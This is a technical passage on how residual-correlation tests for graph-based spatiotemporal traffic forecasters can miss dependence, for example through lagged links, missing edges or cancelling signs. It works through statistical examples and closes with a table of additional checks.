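Zambon and Alippi also mention an extension to "K-hop" and "K-lag" correlations. The first version defines the hops for a single snapshot, by adding an edge between any two sensors that a path of up to $K$ edges connects. (The printed formula counts the sensors on the path instead of its edges, so $K=2$, taken literally, returns the original graph.) Which pairs this adds depends on where the analyst applies it:

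| Extension with $K=2$ | New pairs for A and B | Includes A and B one step later? |
|---|---|---|
| More hops on the sensor graph | None | No |
| More lags for each sensor | Each sensor with itself two steps later | No |
| Two-edge paths on the space-time graph | Each sensor with itself two steps later, and with the other sensor one step later | Yes |

So only paths that combine a step in space with a step in time reach the missed dependency. Adding hops and lags separately, as the names might suggest, leaves it out.

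Torch Spatiotemporal has no option for lagged pairs of different sensors, but the analyst can include them by entering each sensor twice, once with its original residuals and once with those residuals shifted by one step. If the analyst then draws edges only from the originals to the shifted copies of other sensors and sets $\lambda$ to 1, the function treats the lagged pairs as spatial edges.

Testing more lags and both directions takes more computing time, but the loss of power is a more serious problem. On the METR-LA test set, covering both directions along each spatial edge at 12 lags takes about 250 million products, compared with 12 million for the default test. In the two-sensor example, adding all 24 combinations of lag and direction into one total reduces the expected statistic after a day from 5.8 to 1.2. Testing the 24 combinations separately requires a limit of about 3.1, which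 5.8 easily exceeds.

The number of lags to test depends on the network. The residual correlation that Moghadas and colleagues found in Brussels lasted about 40 minutes, or eight five-minute steps, and faded at different speeds in different parts of the road network, so a lag that suits one edge may be wrong for another. *Independence Testing for Temporal Data* presents a test for dependence between two series that also estimates the lag at which the dependence is strongest. It gets its critical values by shuffling one series in blocks, which keeps most of that series' autocorrelation intact. The method assumes stationary series, so traffic residuals need rescaling by time of day first.

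The default temporal edges cover only lag one, so the weekly pattern that Zheng and colleagues found in Graph WaveNet's residuals would not affect the temporal statistic. Joining each detector to itself one week (2,016 steps) later gives about a million edges on the METR-LA test set, which is plenty for a separate test.

### A graph without the right edge

The METR-LA graph has at most 1,515 edges, or 7% of the 21,321 pairs of detectors. The spatial test gives no information about the other 93%.

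Suppose two motorways run side by side, and drivers switch to one when the other jams. If the road distance between their detectors exceeds the graph's cut-off, no edge connects the detectors. A graph network then has no direct way to use one motorway's readings to forecast the other, and the test never multiplies their residuals together, so the forecaster misses the dependency and still passes. Because the same missing edges cause both failures, passing a test on the graph the model uses is weaker evidence than passing on a different graph.

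A graph that was right at first can also become wrong. Cini and colleagues describe a road network where an edge links two detectors directly connected by a road segment, and suggest letting the edges change over time to reflect closures and diversions. A fixed graph would still include the edge for a closed road and lack one for the diversion.

The simplest additional check uses pairs just beyond the cut-off, for example those between one and two times the cut-off distance. These pairs need a separate test with equal weights. Under Li and colleagues' formula, doubling the distance raises the weight to the fourth power, so a weight of 0.1 would fall to 0.0001 and the pair would contribute almost nothing.

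Distance won't help with the two motorways if the detour is long. Randomly chosen pairs are another option, but they are good only at finding correlation throughout the network. If 100 of the 42,642 ordered pairs had a missing link with an average lagged sign of 0.05, a random sample of 1,500 pairs would contain three or four of them, and the expected statistic on the METR-LA test set would be 0.4. If instead every pair had an average sign of just 0.01, the expected statistic would be 32. Random pairs are also a useful baseline. If they have the same correlation score as the graph's edges, the residual correlation doesn't follow the graph, and its cause is more likely to be something that affects the whole network.

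Learning the graph from the residuals can reveal scattered links, but the test then needs fresh data. If the residuals are white and the analyst selects the 1,515 ordered pairs whose lagged signs agree most often, the statistic for those edges is about 85 on the same data. Its expected value on new data is zero. With the 100 missing links above, selecting edges on the first half of the test record would find about 87 of them, and the expected statistic on the second half would be 6.5.

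Some forecasters, including Graph WaveNet, learn a graph during training. A test on that graph can miss correlations just as a test on the supplied graph can, because the learned graph leaves out any link the model failed to learn. The largest-correlation test of Chang, Yao and Zhou doesn't have this weakness because it needs no graph, and there is little reason to skip it on a network of this size.

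Links missing from the sensor graph also affect models of the residuals that use it. Moghadas and colleagues state that Teger "cannot represent missing links or learn a new topology", and that an inaccurate graph can make its assumptions unhelpful. The first claim seems slightly too strong, since Teger also gives each sensor weights on shared hidden factors, through which two sensors with no edge between them can still have correlated errors. The graph only affects how the factors are correlated with each other. But if an important link is missing, the graph doesn't help the model find it. Moghadas and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the graph, but rewiring it at random would better test whether the particular edges matter.

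### Positive and negative correlations that cancel

Suppose the test covers 2,000 edges with Gaussian residuals, and the correlation is +0.5 on 1,000 of them and −0.5 on the other 1,000. A correlation of 0.5 gives an average sign of 1/3, so the statistic would be about $\sqrt{1000}/3 = 10.5$ for the first group alone and about −10.5 for the second. For all 2,000 edges together, it is about zero. If no two edges share a sensor, the test rejects about 4% of the time, less often than for white residuals.

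The spatial and temporal parts can offset each other in the same way, as they partly did for GatedGN on the simulated network. Looking at the two statistics separately avoids this problem, but correlations can still cancel within either one.

An exact balance looks like bad luck, but training can push a model towards it. Take 200 sensors whose readings all have the same variance. Half of them have a coefficient of 0.6 on their previous reading, and the other half 0.4. A forecaster with one shared coefficient, fitted by least squares, will use 0.5. For a sensor with true coefficient $\phi$ and a forecaster that uses $c$, the lag-one autocorrelation of the residuals is

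$$\frac{(\phi-c)(1-c\phi)}{1+c^2-2c\phi}.$$

This correlation is 0.108 for the first half of the sensors and −0.094 for the second. After one day of five-minute readings, the temporal statistics for the two halves are about 11.6 and −10.2, but the statistic for all 200 sensors is only 1.0. Least squares chooses the shared coefficient so that the positive and negative correlations roughly balance, and they nearly cancel when the test adds them.

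The missed improvement is small here, because separate coefficients would reduce the error variance by only 1.2% to 1.5%. When the sensors differ more, the positive and negative scores cancel less exactly. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4, the scores are 0.17 and −0.11, and the network's score is 0.03. The test would reject on a long record, but the small network score would make the problem look minor.

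Pesaran's $CD$ statistic adds up correlations, so it has the same weakness. Suppose there are 16 detectors, ten on one road and six on a parallel road, and traffic that leaves one road joins the other. Errors on the same road have a correlation of 0.5, and errors on different roads have a correlation of −0.5. There are 60 pairs of each kind, so the correlations sum to zero and the expected $CD$ is about zero no matter how long the record is.

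Removing shared effects before the test makes matters worse. An analyst might subtract the network's average residual at each moment, to take out city-wide shocks such as rain, and then check for what is left. The new residuals add up to zero at every moment, and squaring that sum gives

$$0 = \sum_i r_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j.$$

If all sensors have equal variance, the pairwise correlations must therefore add up to $-N/2$, which makes $CD$ about $-\sqrt{n/2}$. With 288 readings, $CD$ is about −12 whether the remaining residuals are white or strongly correlated, so the test is guaranteed to reject and the rejection is uninformative.

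Juodis and Reese show in *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation* (2018) that $CD$ diverges as the record grows, even when the model has accounted for all the shared dependence. This happens both with simple averages over units and with a method that regresses each unit on such averages. They propose multiplying each unit's residuals by a random sign, which restores the usual normal distribution under the null hypothesis but also cancels much of any real correlation.

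This lowered the weighted test's power in their simulations. With three common factors, 50 units and 100 time points, it rejected the null hypothesis 35% of the time in one setting, while a version that adds the absolute values of the largest correlations rejected it every time.

The same subtraction also affects the AZ-whiteness test. Subtracting the average across 207 detectors from white residuals leaves a correlation of −0.005 between every pair of detectors. This correlation is negligible in practice, but it gives a spatial statistic of about −10 on the METR-LA test set.

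### Squares instead of signs

Squaring each pair's result before adding prevents cancellation between pairs. In 1980 Breusch and Pagan proposed adding up the squared correlations of all pairs and multiplying by the number of readings. For the 16 detectors with 100 readings, this gives about 3,000, compared with about 120 for white residuals.

The drawback is that small biases also add up. The expected squared correlation for white Gaussian residuals is $1/(n-1)$, slightly more than the $1/n$ used in the test. With 207 sensors and 50 readings each, the excess across 21,321 pairs makes a 5% test reject white residuals about two thirds of the time. A long record or a corrected benchmark, such as the one Li, Lam and colleagues use, avoids this.

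An analyst can do the same with edge signs by calculating one statistic for each linked pair over the whole record and summing the squares. The table compares this sum with the usual signed total and with a test that uses only the largest pair statistic. It gives each test's approximate chance of detecting each of three patterns at the 5% level, for 1,515 pairs and 6,850 readings.

| Pattern of residual correlation | Signed total | Sum of squares | Largest pair |
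|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 on every pair | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| 0.019 on half the pairs, −0.019 on the rest | 5% | 100% | 71% |
| 0.19 on one pair, 0 on the rest | 6% | 56% | 100% |

Each of the three tests performs badly on a pattern that another detects almost every time. Running all three, each at the 1.7% level, keeps the total false alarm rate at about 5% and reduces power only slightly on a record of this length.

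Squaring doesn't help if the correlation of a single pair changes sign over time. Suppose a graph joins a weather station to a district's electricity meter. A day warmer than forecast raises demand above forecast in summer, because people use more air conditioning, and lowers it below forecast in winter, because they use less heating. If the correlation is 0.2 in summer and −0.2 in winter, with 3,425 readings in each season, the pair's statistics for the two seasons are about 7.5 and −7.5, and the statistic for the whole record is about zero. The analyst has to guess what makes the sign change and split the record accordingly before squaring. Season, time of day and wind direction are sensible first guesses.

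### Correlation in a few sensors or a few hours

A network-wide statistic can miss correlation that always has the same sign if most of the edges don't share it. For example, suppose some detectors have residuals with an autocorrelation of 0.2 and the rest have white residuals. On the METR-LA test set, one such detector has a temporal statistic of 10.6 alone but adds only 0.7 to the network's statistic, so about three are needed to bring the expected total to the 5% limit. On California's 18,000 stations, with the same length of record, about 25 are needed.

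Brief local problems are harder to find because scores for a single sensor or time step also average them away. Suppose an accident affects ten detectors for two hours, and their consecutive residuals agree often enough to give an average sign of 0.4. The table shows the expected temporal statistic for different selections of edges.

| Edges in the statistic | Number of edges | Expected statistic |
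|---|---|---|
| Whole network, whole test set | 1.4 million | 0.08 |
| One affected detector, whole test set | 6,850 | 0.12 |
| All detectors, one affected time step | 207 | 0.28 |
| The ten detectors during the two hours | 240 | 6.2 |

*Where and How to Improve Graph-based Spatio-temporal Predictors* warns that averages per sensor and per time step can miss correlation confined to a small region, and uses local scores for such cases. But a search over 1.4 million neighbourhoods needs a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations. Even if one neighbourhood matched the accident exactly, the search would find it only about three quarters of the time. An analyst would usually miss a smaller or shorter incident without an accident log showing where to look.

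| Failure | What the analyst sees | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged link between two sensors | Spatial and temporal statistics near zero, while one sensor's errors follow another's | Separate tests on lagged edges, by lag and direction |
| Correlation at a long lag | Temporal statistic near zero, with errors that recur daily or weekly | Edges from each sensor to itself a day and a week later |
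| Missing edge in the graph | White residuals on the model's graph, correlated ones on another graph | Largest correlation over all pairs, or edges selected on one half of the record and tested on the other |
| Opposite signs on different pairs | Total near zero, with large positive and negative values for single pairs or sensors | Sum of squared pair statistics |
| Sign that changes over time | Pair statistic near zero for the year but large in each season | Separate statistics by season, hour or weather |
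| Shared effect already removed | $CD$ close to $-\sqrt{n/2}$ | Sum of squares, or Juodis and Reese's version with the largest correlations added |
| Correlation in a few sensors | Small network score, with a few sensors far from zero | One score per sensor, with a stricter limit |
| Correlation in a short incident | All network, sensor and time scores near zero | Local scores, and a check of hours with known incidents |
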